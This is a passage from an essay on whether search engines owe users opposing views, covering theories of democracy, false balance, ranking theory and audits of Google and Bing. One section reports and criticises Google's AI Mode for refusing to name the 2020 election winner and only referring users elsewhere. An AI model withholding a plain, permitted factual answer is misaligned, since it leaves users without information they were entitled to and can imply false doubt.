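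If selling every place in the results is acceptable when users know about it, ranking by relevance alone must be too. An operator could meet Elgesem's standard by posting a notice that it doesn't try to cover both sides of a question. The notice might do some good, but the essay against compulsory voting would still be on the second page. Elgesem's argument could require more of a company that has promised more. If Google told users that its handbook's line about diverse results was its policy, it would owe them a serious attempt to provide such results.

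According to a Las Vegas Weekly review of his book *#Republic*, Sunstein responds to media owners who invoke the First Amendment against regulation. He points out that they already benefit from regulation, since the government protects their rights, by force if necessary, and says that asking them to help democracy in return is not a heavy burden. This answers owners who claim to operate in a market free of government. But it doesn't justify a special duty on search engines, because the government protects the rights of other businesses too. Sunstein's proposals range from voluntary self-regulation and "serendipity buttons" on Facebook to must-carry rules, which oblige a company to carry certain content, and he warns that government intervention can go too far.

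Reliance and trust therefore establish that search engines owe their users something. To show that this includes opposing views, a defender of the duty has to appeal to the importance of informed voting and to how small a burden the extra essay is. That seems to me a reasonable case for a moral duty on a dominant search engine, at least on political questions that users will vote on. The case is much weaker for a small search engine that tells its users it does something else.

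### What four theories of democracy would put in the top ten

Even people who accept the duty may disagree about which results would fulfil it, because they disagree about the role citizens should play in a democracy. Helberger compares liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical theories of democracy, and asks how a news organisation should choose stories for its readers under each. Her distinctions also apply to search, with some adjustment.

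In liberal theories of democracy, citizens mainly need enough information to vote, and otherwise may read what they like. Search results should not deliberately exclude any opinion, but no opinion has a right to an audience, and popular ones can be more prominent. In participatory theories, citizens should be active and put the common good ahead of their own interests, so the results should include every significant group in society and give people the background they need to take part. In deliberative theories, people work out their opinions by confronting reasons they don't share, so each view should be equally prominent however many people hold it, and a calm tone is better than a provocative one. In critical theories, the results should rank the voices of people whom public debate ignores higher, including angry ones.

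Suppose that 70% of a country's adults favour compulsory voting and 30% oppose it. The top ten might then look like this:

| Theory | Possible results for "should voting be compulsory" |
|---|---|
| Liberal | About seven pages in favour and three against, if popularity decides; users can change the settings and get another mix |
| Participatory | Six in favour and two against, from parties, unions, churches and charities, plus two background pages on how fines work and how to join the public consultation |
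| Deliberative | Four in favour, four against and two that set the arguments side by side, with measured writing near the top |
| Critical | Six from people the debate tends to overlook, such as homeless voters who would struggle to pay a fine, and four from the main campaigns |

The participatory row follows Helberger's summary of the four types, where she calls for representing the main viewpoints proportionally. Elsewhere in the article she lists equality, rather than proportionality, among participatory values, so another reader might split those eight pages evenly.

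Only the deliberative list has the equal shares that people often picture when they ask for "both sides". The liberal list could look much like ordinary relevance ranking, and a liberal might well conclude that the only duty is not to leave anyone out on purpose. The critical list may contain few opponents of compulsory voting, because an unpopular opinion is not always held by an overlooked group. The 30% who oppose compulsion could include a wealthy think tank, and some homeless voters may want compulsion because it would force politicians to notice them.

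Mill thought that on the great open questions of politics, whichever opinion is in the minority at a particular time and place deserves encouragement as well as tolerance. He would therefore probably have wanted more than three pages against compulsory voting here. In a country where most people opposed compulsory voting, the same principle would favour pages supporting it.

Helberger observes that if the purpose is to challenge each person, as it is in deliberative theory, the right results depend on what that person already believes. A firm supporter of compulsory voting should see the case against it first, and a firm opponent should see the case for it. A fixed list with four results for each side only approximates this. Supporters of the theory may not welcome this consequence, because tailoring the results properly would take personalisation, which Pariser blamed for narrowing people's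 views, and the operator would need to know or guess each user's politics.

Narrow results have democratic uses too. Helberger suggests they can help expert citizens become more expert and give marginalised groups a place to build confidence before they speak to everyone else. Disabled voters organising against fines might learn more from ten pages by people in their position than from another five explaining why fines are fair.

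Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard, and that news organisations can choose according to their mission. A public broadcaster might take the deliberative approach and a civil rights group the critical one. Choosing is harder for a general search engine, because its users include supporters of each of the four theories, and any default list would reflect a view of democracy that many of them reject.

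## The case for following the evidence rather than balancing sides

Supporters of a third position hold that a search engine should give people the best-supported answer to their question, and that a refuted view should get no more prominence than the evidence for it deserves, however many people believe it. Four pages in favour and four against may be a fair way to present compulsory voting. But the same rule would give Kenya as many pages as Hawaii in a search for Barack Obama's birthplace, and a reader who trusted the list might conclude that nobody knows where he was born.

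People who favor following the evidence also oppose ranking by relevance alone. Someone who types "proof Obama was born in Kenya" has asked for one side, and a page promising such proof closely matches the query. A search engine operator that followed the evidence would still rank the birth certificate above that page.

### How balance can mislead

*Balance as Bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004), the classic study of false balance, examined a sample of 636 articles on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation could explain all of it. About a third mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, and only about 6% presented the human contribution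 alone. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a discernible human influence on the climate in 1995.

The journalists were following an ordinary rule of fairness by quoting both sides. Each article might have looked reasonable to its editor, but together they gave readers a picture of the science that few climate scientists would have recognised. The study measured what the papers printed, not what readers believed, so it doesn't show how many people the coverage misled. It is still a reason to be wary of quotas in search results, because requiring equal numbers of pages from each side would build the same mistake into software.

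The warning applies to whether human emissions warm the planet, but not in the same way to whether a country should tax them, because that is partly a question about who ought to pay.

Search engines can also create false balance by treating sources of unequal reliability as equals. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes a report by Common Sense, an American organisation that reviews media for families. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches using accounts set up for children of 11 and 15, and audited over 2,100 of the sources cited by Google's AI features. They found that these features treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. A child asking about a medicine could therefore see a stranger's guess presented as if it were as reliable as a hospital's advice.

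### Simpson's argument for objectivity

The philosopher Thomas Simpson gave a more general reason to care about the order of results. *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012), a blog post named after his article of the same year, summarises and then criticises his argument. Simpson regards a search engine as a "surrogate expert", a stand-in for a knowledgeable friend who could tell you where to look. He judges it partly by how completely it finds the relevant pages, how quickly users reach one, and whether it puts credible sources first, which he calls authority prioritisation. He also wants the results to be objective, meaning that their order "represents a defensible judgement about the relative relevance of available online reports".

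He illustrates objectivity with a search for "important philosophers". Suppose the top third of the results are all German, the middle third are neither German nor French, and the bottom third are all French. Every philosopher on the list may deserve to be there, but someone who reads only the top will get a false idea of the subject. Ranking by relevance alone cannot detect this problem.

Simpson mainly criticised personalisation, which he expected to reinforce people's preference for information they agree with. He thought only "epistemic saints", who look for opposing views every time they search, would be immune. He advised serious enquirers to turn personalisation off. He also argued that objectivity is a public good, so governments have at least an initial reason to regulate search engines.

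Objectivity in this sense isn't quite the same as following the evidence. When two sides have similar support, it requires the engine to mix their results rather than stack one side above the other, which is close to what defenders of balance want. And if campaigners fill the web with pages repeating a false claim, a ranking that faithfully reflected the available pages would repeat it too. The blog post makes a related point about "swamping" a topic and blames the people who publish and link to pages. That may be fair, but it doesn't help the reader. An engine that can recognise reliable sources should use that ability, so the case for following the evidence depends on Simpson's authority prioritisation as much as on objectivity.

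### When is a question really open?

An operator that wants to follow the evidence must distinguish settled questions from open ones. Philosophers of education have worked on this problem because teachers face it in class. A teacher can teach a claim directively, aiming to persuade pupils that it is true or false, or non-directively, helping them understand the arguments without trying to persuade them.

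Michael Hand argued in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) that teachers should treat a question as controversial only when people can reasonably give contrary answers to it. He calls this the epistemic criterion. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because one side may have no good reasons for its view.

The behavioural criterion counts a question as controversial whenever people disagree about it. Hand objects that this "lets in too much", according to *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a study guide to one of Hand's articles. Some people deny that the Earth is round, but no school should teach its shape as an open question. Petrovic (2016) makes the same point about Holocaust denial in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, and asks how many people have to disagree before the criterion applies. If a search engine used this criterion, any sufficiently vocal group could make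 it treat a settled question as open.

Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, don't settle it. Hand thinks this is a sensible limit on what a state may force people to do but a poor guide to what schools may teach. The state shouldn't compel anyone to eat vegetables, but a school can encourage pupils to eat them, because giving people good reasons isn't coercion. The same argument can be made for search engines, since listing sound nutritional research first doesn't force anybody to change their diet.

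Hand's criterion applies to moral questions as well as factual ones. He used it to consider whether homosexual acts are wrong, examined three arguments that they are, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that teachers should encourage pupils to believe such acts are morally acceptable. A search engine operator that adopted the whole criterion would have to assess moral arguments in the same way. Many people who want search engines to follow the evidence are thinking only of factual questions, and would presumably be alarmed to see Google do this.

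Petrovic doubts that the criterion has a fixed standard of reason to apply. What counts as reasonable has changed over time, and he thinks Hand needs to explain where the standards come from and why they should hold everywhere. Hand has dismissed this kind of objection as relativism, and he still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2026). Petrovic's objection is stronger for moral questions than for the question of where Obama was born, because a change in what counts as reasonable wouldn't alter the records.

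John Tillson's *When to Teach for Belief* (2017) offers a narrower version of the criterion that suits search engines better. It rejects Hand's two main arguments for the criterion but keeps it for "momentous" propositions, those where a false belief could do real harm. On this version, an operator would have a strong duty to get vaccine safety right and a much weaker one to correct a harmless myth about a film star. The operator would have to judge the stakes as well as the evidence.

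### Four test questions

Obama's birthplace is the easy case. Plenty of people have disagreed about it, so it passes the behavioural test, but there is no reasonable argument that he was born in Kenya. An operator can answer "Honolulu" and still include pages that explain how the rumour spread and why it is false. A historian who searches for the original claims should also be able to find them, since following the evidence affects the order of results and needn't involve removing any.

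Hemilä and Chalker (2013), in *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold*, pooled the results of trials testing whether vitamin C prevents colds. Among the more than 10,000 participants drawn from the general population, regular supplements didn't make colds noticeably less common. They did shorten colds slightly, by about 8% in adults, and in five small trials with marathon runners, skiers and soldiers they halved the risk of catching one. The best-supported answer to "Does vitamin C prevent colds?" is therefore "not for most people", with an exception for groups like those in the five trials. Search results split evenly between yes and no would hide this answer, and a flat "no" would leave out the exception, which matters to a marathon runner.

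Not all health questions have evidence this good. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 Microsoft's search engine, Bing, began giving answers with several perspectives on some sensitive queries, such as "is hot yoga good for you?" That format could be sensible when the research is limited, but it would be a bad one for questions about vitamin C.

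The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 is a harder case. In March 2021 a joint study by the World Health Organization and China called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", although the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open. The month before, Facebook had started removing claims that the virus was man-made, and it stopped in May. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. A search engine that had followed the joint study in 2021 would have pushed down a view that the CIA later favoured.

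This doesn't refute the position, because the evidence in 2021 didn't justify such confidence. The question was open by Hand's criterion, so the results should have included serious arguments for both origins. The mistake would have been to treat an official verdict as if it were the evidence. This mistake is easy to make, because software can recognise a health authority's website much more easily than it can tell whether the authority has good grounds for what it publishes.

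Compulsory voting is different because evidence can settle only part of the dispute. Australian turnout rose from about 59% in 1922 to 91% in 1925, after parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, so an operator could lower a page that denied any effect on turnout. But reasonable people would still disagree about values, and under Hand's criterion a teacher should not push either answer. The criterion doesn't specify how many pages a search engine should give each side. The operator can use evidence to remove bad arguments from the top of both lists, but needs some other principle to combine what is left.

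### When AI Mode wouldn't name the winner

On 28 October 2026, six days before the US midterm elections, people noticed that Google's AI Mode, the part of its search engine that replies in prose, wouldn't say who had won the 2020 presidential election. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that it named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, but for 2020 told users to consult the official results from the Federal Election Commission. The writer Charles C. Mann asked about 2020 and 2024 about a minute apart, in queries that differed only in the year, and AI Mode named the winner only for 2024.

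Joe Biden won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) found that AI Mode would not name the winner, though Google's separate Gemini app gave the right answer on the same day. According to *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026), AI Mode did name Biden for a Fast Company journalist in Britain until she made her connection appear to come from the United States.

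Google said it checks election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent contests and against historical records for older ones. It said there was a "technical gap" for 2020 and that the 2022 Senate races had the same problem. By the following day, AI Mode was naming Biden. Google's explanation is plausible, since a contest could be too old for one source and too recent for the other, but outsiders can't check it. Some users suspected a political motive because Trump has never accepted the result.

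Whatever the cause, AI Mode didn't answer the question and sent the user elsewhere. False balance would have meant presenting Trump's claim to have won as a serious rival to the official result, even though the courts have repeatedly rejected his allegations of fraud. AI Mode avoided that, but it also didn't give the plain answer, which would have named Biden and perhaps added that Trump disputes the result and has lost in court.

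A user who gets a direct answer about the 2016 and 2024 elections but only a referral for 2020 may reasonably infer that something is doubtful about 2020, even though the system has asserted nothing false. Silence would be less misleading if AI Mode referred every question about a past election to the official results, but that would also be less useful. Silence makes most sense when there is no answer yet, as on election night, or when the system has tried and failed to verify one. If Google's account is right, the second reason applied here, and it would have been better to tell users that the check had failed.

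Google's AI features have responded selectively before. The Independent found that a search about whether Trump was in cognitive decline produced no AI summary, while the same search about Biden did. Google replied that the features "won't show a response to every query". There is a good case for showing no summary on such questions, because the evidence on a living politician's mental state is much weaker than the evidence on who won an election, but that case applies equally to both men. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that from about February 2026 Google's AI replaced some written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election queries. The operator still influences what people read through the order of those links.

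### Who judges the evidence?

The obvious objection to following the evidence is that somebody has to decide what it supports, and may be wrong. Readers can easily find another newspaper when a small one makes a mistake, but a dominant search engine would pass the same mistake to most of the public at once. A company or government that controlled the search engine's judgments could also present its own opinions as evidence.

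Coghlan and colleagues describe four possible roles for a search engine, which differ in how far the operator intervenes. A "Customer Servant" returns what the query literally asks for, and a "Librarian" works out what the user wants. A "Journalist" also makes sure that the user sees some accurate information, such as a correction placed near a conspiracy theory. A "Teacher" gives people what it judges correct and demotes or removes the rest. Coghlan and colleagues think something like the Journalist might have been justified during the COVID-19 pandemic, since misinformed people could infect others. The Teacher seems disproportionate to them. They also point out that some people read false health stories out of curiosity or to debunk them, and a strict engine would get in their way.

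The usual reply to the objection is that relevance ranking already depends on judgments of quality. Search engines treat the standing of the institution behind a page, and links from other sites, as signs of its worth. They remove spam because somebody has decided it has no value to users. In its handbook, Google already tells raters to expect medical pages to match well-established consensus. Coghlan and colleagues give Boolean search as an example of a system with almost none of these judgments. It returns every document containing the chosen words, in no particular order. Lawyers and medical researchers still use such systems, but a web search of this kind would return millions of unsorted pages.

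This reply rebuts the view that search engines should make no judgments at all, but it doesn't show that every further judgment is harmless. Deciding that a teaching hospital is generally more reliable than an anonymous forum is easier, and less open to abuse, than deciding that a particular claim about a virus is false. Software that made the second kind of decision would have to learn from examples labeled by people. It would leave some dangerous pages near the top and push down some sound ones, and an operator can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. It seems right to risk demoting a few good pages to keep a fake cancer cure out of the top results, but a strict rule would do less good and more harm on the origin of a virus, because the evidence is incomplete and readers can't do much with the answer.

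Mill thought we are entitled to rely on an opinion only because other people are free to disprove it and have failed. A search engine that made critics of a consensus impossible to find would therefore weaken the grounds for trusting that consensus, even when the consensus was right. Operators can avoid this by putting the best-supported answer first while still letting readers find serious criticism.

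## Whether the most relevant pages cover more than one side

How much the three positions would change in practice depends on whether relevance ranking already returns pages from more than one side. If the ten most relevant pages about compulsory voting usually included several from each side, leaving users to seek out other views would do little harm, and a duty to show opposing views would rarely require anything. But the theory behind relevance ranking gives no reason to expect such a mix, and researchers who have looked for one have often not found it.

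### When scoring each page separately works

The probability ranking principle is to list documents from most to least likely to be relevant, and it has a short proof. Suppose an operator has ten places to fill and wants to show as many useful pages as possible. The expected number of useful pages is the sum of the ten pages' probabilities of being useful. If the list contains a page with a probability of 0.5 and omits one with 0.7, swapping them adds 0.2 to the sum. Repeating such swaps until none raises the sum leaves the ten pages with the highest probabilities. Putting them in descending order also maximizes the expected number of useful pages for a user who stops after three.

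Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, accept that under reasonable assumptions the principle maximises the expected number of relevant documents. It therefore does best on the two standard measures, precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the system returns).

The proof assumes that each useful page adds the same amount whatever else the user has read. It doesn't require the pages to differ, so ten copies of one essay, each with a 0.7 probability of being useful, have the same expected total of 7 as ten unrelated essays with that probability. The assumption often fails, and Zhai and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A second essay making the same case adds little, and a user may need several documents that work together, so the value of each depends on the others. For instance, an essay against compulsory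 voting may be worth more to someone who has read the case in favour and can now compare the two.

Gordon and Lenk (1992), in *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?*, name three conditions that the principle depends on. The probabilities of relevance must be calibrated, so that about 70% of the pages rated at 0.7 turn out to be relevant. There must be no uncertainty about the computed probabilities, and users must judge each page independently of the others. If any of these conditions fails, another order may serve the user better.

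Robertson knew about the problem when he defended the principle in 1977, and thought it lay mainly in considering each document independently. His paper includes a counterexample from the information scientist William Cooper, and *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (Li and Zhang, 2013) sets it out in full. Any one of nine documents would satisfy 100 users, but only a tenth document would satisfy another 50. The system can't tell which group a user belongs to, so each of the nine documents has a two-thirds chance of being relevant and the tenth has a one-third chance. The principle therefore ranks the tenth document last. The 100 users find what they need in first place, while the other 50 have to go through nine useless documents. Moving the tenth document up to second place doesn't affect the larger group, because they stop at the first, and it cuts the average position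 at which users find a satisfying document from 4 to about 1.3.

### One hundred people ask about compulsory voting

Controversial queries often come from users who want different things, as in Cooper's example. Suppose 100 people preparing for debates type "should voting be compulsory". Sixty would find any page in favour useful and no page against, and the other forty the reverse. A page in favour then has a 0.6 probability of being useful to the next searcher and a page against has 0.4, so the probability ranking principle fills all ten places with pages in favour.

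| Top ten results | Useful pages per user, on average | Users who find at least one useful page | Users served if everyone needs both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in favour | 6.0 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine in favour, one against | 5.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Five in favour, five against | 5.0 | 100 | 100 |

The one-sided list has the highest average, but only because sixty users get ten useful pages each while forty get none. The last column covers the case where all 100 users are undecided voters who need at least one page from each side. The one-sided list then serves none of them, even though every page on it is about the right subject.

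The size of the majority makes no difference to this list. With 51 users in favour and 49 against, every page in favour would still outscore every page against. Because the principle scores each page separately, it would still give all ten places to pages in favour.

The table doesn't support equal shares either. Replacing one page serves the other forty users and lowers the average number of useful pages per user by 0.2. Replacing four more lowers it by another 0.8 without serving anyone new. The case for further opposing pages depends on how reliable they are. Suppose each page has only an even chance of satisfying a user on its side, independently of the other pages. The one-sided list then satisfies just under 60 users, the list with one opposing page about 80, and the evenly divided list about 97, which is the most that any split can achieve. Equal shares can therefore be best even when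 users aren't equally divided, because an operator who isn't sure which pages are good needs to include several for each group.

Chen and Karger studied a similar goal, giving each user at least one relevant document. They point out that a system that misjudges what a user wants will repeat the mistake all the way down the list. For "Trojan horse", which can mean malicious software or the wooden horse of Greek legend, ranking by probability picks the likelier meaning and relies on it entirely. They advised deciding which outcome matters and then ranking the documents to maximise its expected value. Ranking by probability suits a lawyer who wants every relevant precedent, but it is the wrong method for someone who needs one good answer. In tests on standard document collections, the ranking Chen and Karger built for their goal found at least one relevant document more often than ranking by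 probability did. It also covered more subtopics, although they hadn't set out to make the results diverse.

Choosing pages only for their usefulness therefore produces some range of views, as long as searchers want different things. If all 100 searchers would find only pages in favour useful, anyone who wants to add a page against must justify it by Mill's reasons or by the interests of other voters.

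### How wording and clicks can tilt a list

In the example, a majority among the users tilted the results. The wording of the query can also tilt them, through the narrow search effect.

In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) took questions with two opposed answers, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, and gave retrieval systems one of the answers as the query. The top five passages leaned further towards whichever answer they entered. This happened with every system they tried on Wikipedia, and with all but one on web pages.

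A search engine that learns from clicks can tilt its results further towards one side. Suppose two equally well-written essays on compulsory voting, one for and one against, take the top two places. Each of 100 searchers clicks on the essay they agree with if they notice it. Everyone notices the first essay, but only half notice the second. If 60 of the searchers support compulsory voting and the essay in favour is first, it gets 60 clicks and the essay against gets 20. If the essay against is first, it gets 40 clicks and the essay in favour gets 30. Either way, the first essay gets more clicks, so ranking by raw click counts can keep it there even if it started first by chance and argues for the less popular side.

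An operator can correct for this by dividing each essay's clicks by the share of users who noticed it. That gives 60 and 40 whichever essay started on top, so the essay in favour always ends up first. But this order follows users' opinions, which don't show which essay is better argued. Real search engines combine clicks with many other signals, so they are probably less prone to either problem than this example suggests.

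In 2013, Microsoft researcher Ryen White found an early sign of tilted rankings, using medical questions with yes-or-no answers. According to *Bias or Balance?* (Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski, 2026), he showed that the ranking favoured positive answers, apparently regardless of which answer was correct. This is more worrying for medicine than for compulsory voting, because a person who asks whether a treatment works may act on a false "yes". The search technology White studied is now out of date, but later researchers have found a similar lean towards agreement in quite different systems.

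### What retrieval systems find on contentious questions

Chen and Choi's main experiment measured how often a retrieval system finds every side of a question. They assembled BERDS, a collection of 3,208 contentious questions from debate websites and American opinion surveys. Each question has a list of opposing answers, usually two. A language model wrote most of the answers. A system succeeds on a question if its top five passages, each about 100 words long, together express every answer on the list.

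The best results came when NV-Embed-v2, which led a standard ranking of such models in October 2024, searched a web snapshot of 906 million passages. About 67% of the passages it returned expressed at least one of the listed answers, but the top five covered all the answers for only about 40% of the questions. When the same model searched pages that Google had returned for each question, its top five did so for about 35%.

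Even 40% is lower than chance would predict. If each on-point passage were equally likely to take either side, the top five would include both sides of a two-sided question roughly 55% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the on-point passages clustered on certain questions. The shortfall suggests that the passages a system picks for a question tend to take the same side, as one would expect from a method that scores every passage against the same query and ignores the rest of the list.

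The missing views were usually in the collection being searched. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several weaker systems. With the web snapshot, the pool covered every answer for 89% of the questions. With Wikipedia it did so for only 63%, so the collection itself was part of the problem there. These results show that a better selection was possible for most questions, although a pool of several hundred passages will naturally cover more than a list of five.

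These figures are approximate because a language model judged whether each passage expressed an answer. Its judgments matched those of human annotators about 88% of the time, while two humans matched each other 85% of the time. But most passages don't express any given answer, so labeling most of them "no" could also produce quite high agreement. The model labeled passages "yes" about as often as the humans did, which makes the overall percentages more reliable than its judgment on any single question.

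When the systems in Chen and Choi's comparison found only one side, each usually found the supporting side. The web may contain more pages in favour of most proposals, because people who want a change write about it more than people who are content without it.

In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing claims, so any lean in the results must have come from the retrieval systems. Their queries named a proposal, such as tougher protection for animals in Africa, without asking for either side. On average, the top result still supported the proposal 58.5% of the time. A likely reason is that even a neutral query states the proposal, and a claim that agrees with the proposal will usually resemble it more closely than an objection does. The lean is modest for one result, but across many topics it would give users a consistently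 more positive picture of the proposals they looked up.

### What Google and Bing have shown

Commercial search engines rank pages by much more than how well they match the query, so they could in principle avoid these problems. Researchers can't see how the engines rank pages, but they can collect the results and label each page's stance.

Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, measured the balance of news search results from Google and Bing in 2018. They entered 57 questions from ProCon.org, a website about controversial issues, and paid three people to judge whether each article in the top ten was for, against, neutral or off topic. They treated equal numbers of articles for and against as the ideal. On average, articles for outnumbered articles against by less than a third of an article per top ten, a difference small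 enough to be chance.

Opposite leans cancel out in an average like this, so an engine that returned only articles in favour of school uniforms and only articles against a lower drinking age would score zero. Gezici and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the lean on each question, regardless of its direction. On a typical question, one side led by about 2.6 articles in ten on one engine and 2.2 on the other. Some lean is unavoidable, because a handful of opinionated articles will rarely divide evenly. But "no stance bias" describes the engines' results across all topics, and a user who looked up one topic could still get a noticeably one-sided list.

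Most of the articles were neutral, which is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Gezici and colleagues used this label both for articles that simply gave information and for articles that discussed several viewpoints. An undecided voter can learn both sides' arguments from a neutral article that discusses them, but not from one that only reports turnout figures. A page of ten neutral results might therefore cover many viewpoints or contain no arguments at all.

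Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, used finer labels and looked further down the list. In December 2021 they ran 15 queries about atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms on two popular search engines and collected the top 50 results each time. Six expert annotators divided up the pages and labelled each one using Draws's seven-point stance scale and types of reason. In the ideal list, the two sides would balance each other, every strength of opinion would be equally common, and each would come with a wide range of reasons. The researchers scored each list from 0 (ideal) to 1 (the greatest possible bias), with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the bias, and gave higher-ranked results more weight.

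The scores ranged in size from 0.20 to 0.53. Based on the scores in the paper's table, 24 of the 30 lists leaned towards the supporting side, although the number given in its text is 26. Either way, most lists leaned in the same direction as in the studies of retrieval systems.

Neutral wording didn't reliably balance the results. The query "should we have intellectual property rights or not" scored 0.34 on one engine and 0.43 on the other. A loaded query, "why intellectual property rights don't work", scored 0.38 and 0.31, and its results still leaned towards supporting such rights. Urminsky's neutral queries about caffeine returned a mix, so careful wording seems to work better on some topics than on others. The engine mattered too. Results for "atheism vs theism" leaned against atheism on one engine and equally in favour of it on the other.

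Users who read only the first page of results may see the most biased part of the list. The lists had an average bias of 0.47 over the top ten results, compared with 0.33 over all 50. Part of this gap comes from the measure. Draws and colleagues distinguished seven strengths of opinion, and a list of two or three results can't include them all, so short lists automatically score badly. Three topics are also too few to support a general estimate. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a neutral question to a good search engine normally returns a balanced first page.

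The most recent audit, which Schultheiß and colleagues published in March 2026, covers results from May 2024, shortly before the European Parliament election. They based 38 queries on policy statements from Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare their views with the parties' positions, and collected the top ten results from Google and Bing in Germany. Five students judged whether each page agreed with the statement. On Google, 51% of the pages were neutral, 21% agreed and 13% disagreed. On Bing, 46% were neutral, 36% agreed and 5% disagreed. The students' votes on the remaining pages were tied. Google returned at least one disagreeing page for 21 of the statements, and Bing for 8.

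The wording of the queries may explain part of this lean towards agreement. Wahl-O-Mat's statements have to take a side so that voters can respond to them, and some of the queries kept that slant. The mix of sources also contributed. Of the 81 agreeing pages from public authorities on Bing, 55 came from the European Union's website, and we would expect EU institutions to support many EU policies. Pages from political parties and interest groups, where a voter might look for committed arguments, were the least common type and appeared only on Google.

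The comparison between the two engines is less reliable than the overall pattern because different students judged Google's and Bing's pages, and students who judged the same page agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Schultheiß and colleagues also warn that equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pages could create false balance on topics such as climate policy.

### The charge of a leftward tilt

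A list can be balanced between "for" and "against" and still favour one political camp. Conservatives have often accused search engines of this. In 2018 Donald Trump complained that Google showed only negative news about him, and Google replied that it doesn't bias its results towards any political ideology. In *The Algorithmic Tilt* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearPolitics, Frank Filingeri argues more broadly that search engines and AI systems draw on news outlets, universities and online encyclopedias that share a progressive outlook, so their output would lean left even if nobody intended it. He offers no data, but two of the audits are relevant to the question.

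Gezici and colleagues asked a separate group of raters whether conservatives or liberals would be more likely to answer "yes" to each of the 57 questions, so that they could convert stances into political leanings. For example, an article in favour of legal abortion counted as liberal, and one in favour of the American embargo on Cuba counted as conservative. Suppose an engine returns four articles for legal abortion and two against, and two articles for the embargo and four against. Six articles are in favour and six against, but eight are liberal and four are conservative.

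The results followed this pattern on a smaller scale. Liberal articles outnumbered conservative ones by about 1.4 in ten on one engine and 1.3 on the other, differences too large to attribute to chance. But the measure assumes that equal shares are right for every question. One of the 57 questions was whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, and the raters assigned it to one of the two camps, presumably the liberal one. If so, an engine would have raised its liberal score by returning pages that accurately reported the scientific evidence. One question can't account for the whole difference, but the study doesn't separate questions of fact from questions of value, so it can't establish how much of the lean was unjustified.

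Schultheiß and colleagues entered the majority stance of the search results on each statement into Wahl-O-Mat, as if it were a voter's answer, to see which parties matched. Left-leaning parties generally matched better than right-leaning ones. The Social Democrats matched Google's results at 57% and Bing's at 54%, while the conservative Christian Democrats and the far-right Alternative for Germany both matched Google's at 47% and Bing's at 45%. But the closest match, at 92% on Google and 79% on Bing, was a party that campaigns only for medical research into ageing and answered "neutral" to every statement. So only a few statements can have had a clear majority for either side on Google, and the gap between left and right depends on those few. One of them may well have been the proposal to abandon the EU's goal of climate neutrality, which 60% of Google's pages opposed.

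Zhao and colleagues found the opposite tilt, towards the right, in research systems, so matching text to queries does not always favour the left. They gave six retrieval systems a collection of news articles divided equally between left-wing, right-wing and centrist outlets, and searched for topics without naming a political side. A system with no lean would have drawn a third of its relevant articles from each group. Right-wing outlets supplied between 38% and 44% for five systems and more for the sixth, while left-wing outlets never supplied more than about a third.

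These findings are compatible if the lean on Google and Bing comes mainly from the sources they index and rank highly. Schultheiß and colleagues suggest something similar. Public authorities and news organisations dominated the search results they studied, so if those sources express liberal views more often, the results will lean liberal too. Filingeri gives a similar explanation and may be right about the direction of the tilt. But "a solid wall of progressive framing" doesn't fit the data, since most articles in the 2018 audit were neutral and the liberal lead was little more than one article in ten.

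To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to compare the stances of all the pages an engine could have shown with the stances of those in its top ten. If 60% of the available articles about the Cuba embargo opposed it, six opposing articles in the top ten would match the supply, but nine would suggest that the ranking had increased their share. Gezici and colleagues considered paying people to label the full lists of results but found it too expensive, and suggested using software instead.

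## Whether personalisation or users' own choices narrow what people see

The audits of Google and Bing treated each engine's results for a query as a single list. Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* that the engine adapts its results to each user's past behaviour, so no single list exists. If he was right, an audit can't show what a particular voter sees when she looks up compulsory voting, and an operator who wanted to broaden the results would have to broaden millions of different lists.

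### What Pariser claimed

*Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) quotes the anecdote that opens Pariser's book. In the spring of 2010, while oil from a BP well was spilling into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got links about the spill on her first page, while the other got investment information and nothing about the spill except an advert from BP. Pariser guessed that personalisation might also affect searches on disputed questions. A search for "stem cells" might give "diametrically opposed results" to scientists who support the research and activists who oppose it, and "proof of climate change" might bring up different pages for an environmentalist and an oil executive.

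He claims that people who type the same query get different results, and that the differences confirm what each person already thinks. The BP story supports only the first claim. Both friends were left-leaning women in the north-east of the United States, so politics doesn't easily explain the difference in their results, and investment information doesn't confirm anyone's opinion of an oil spill.

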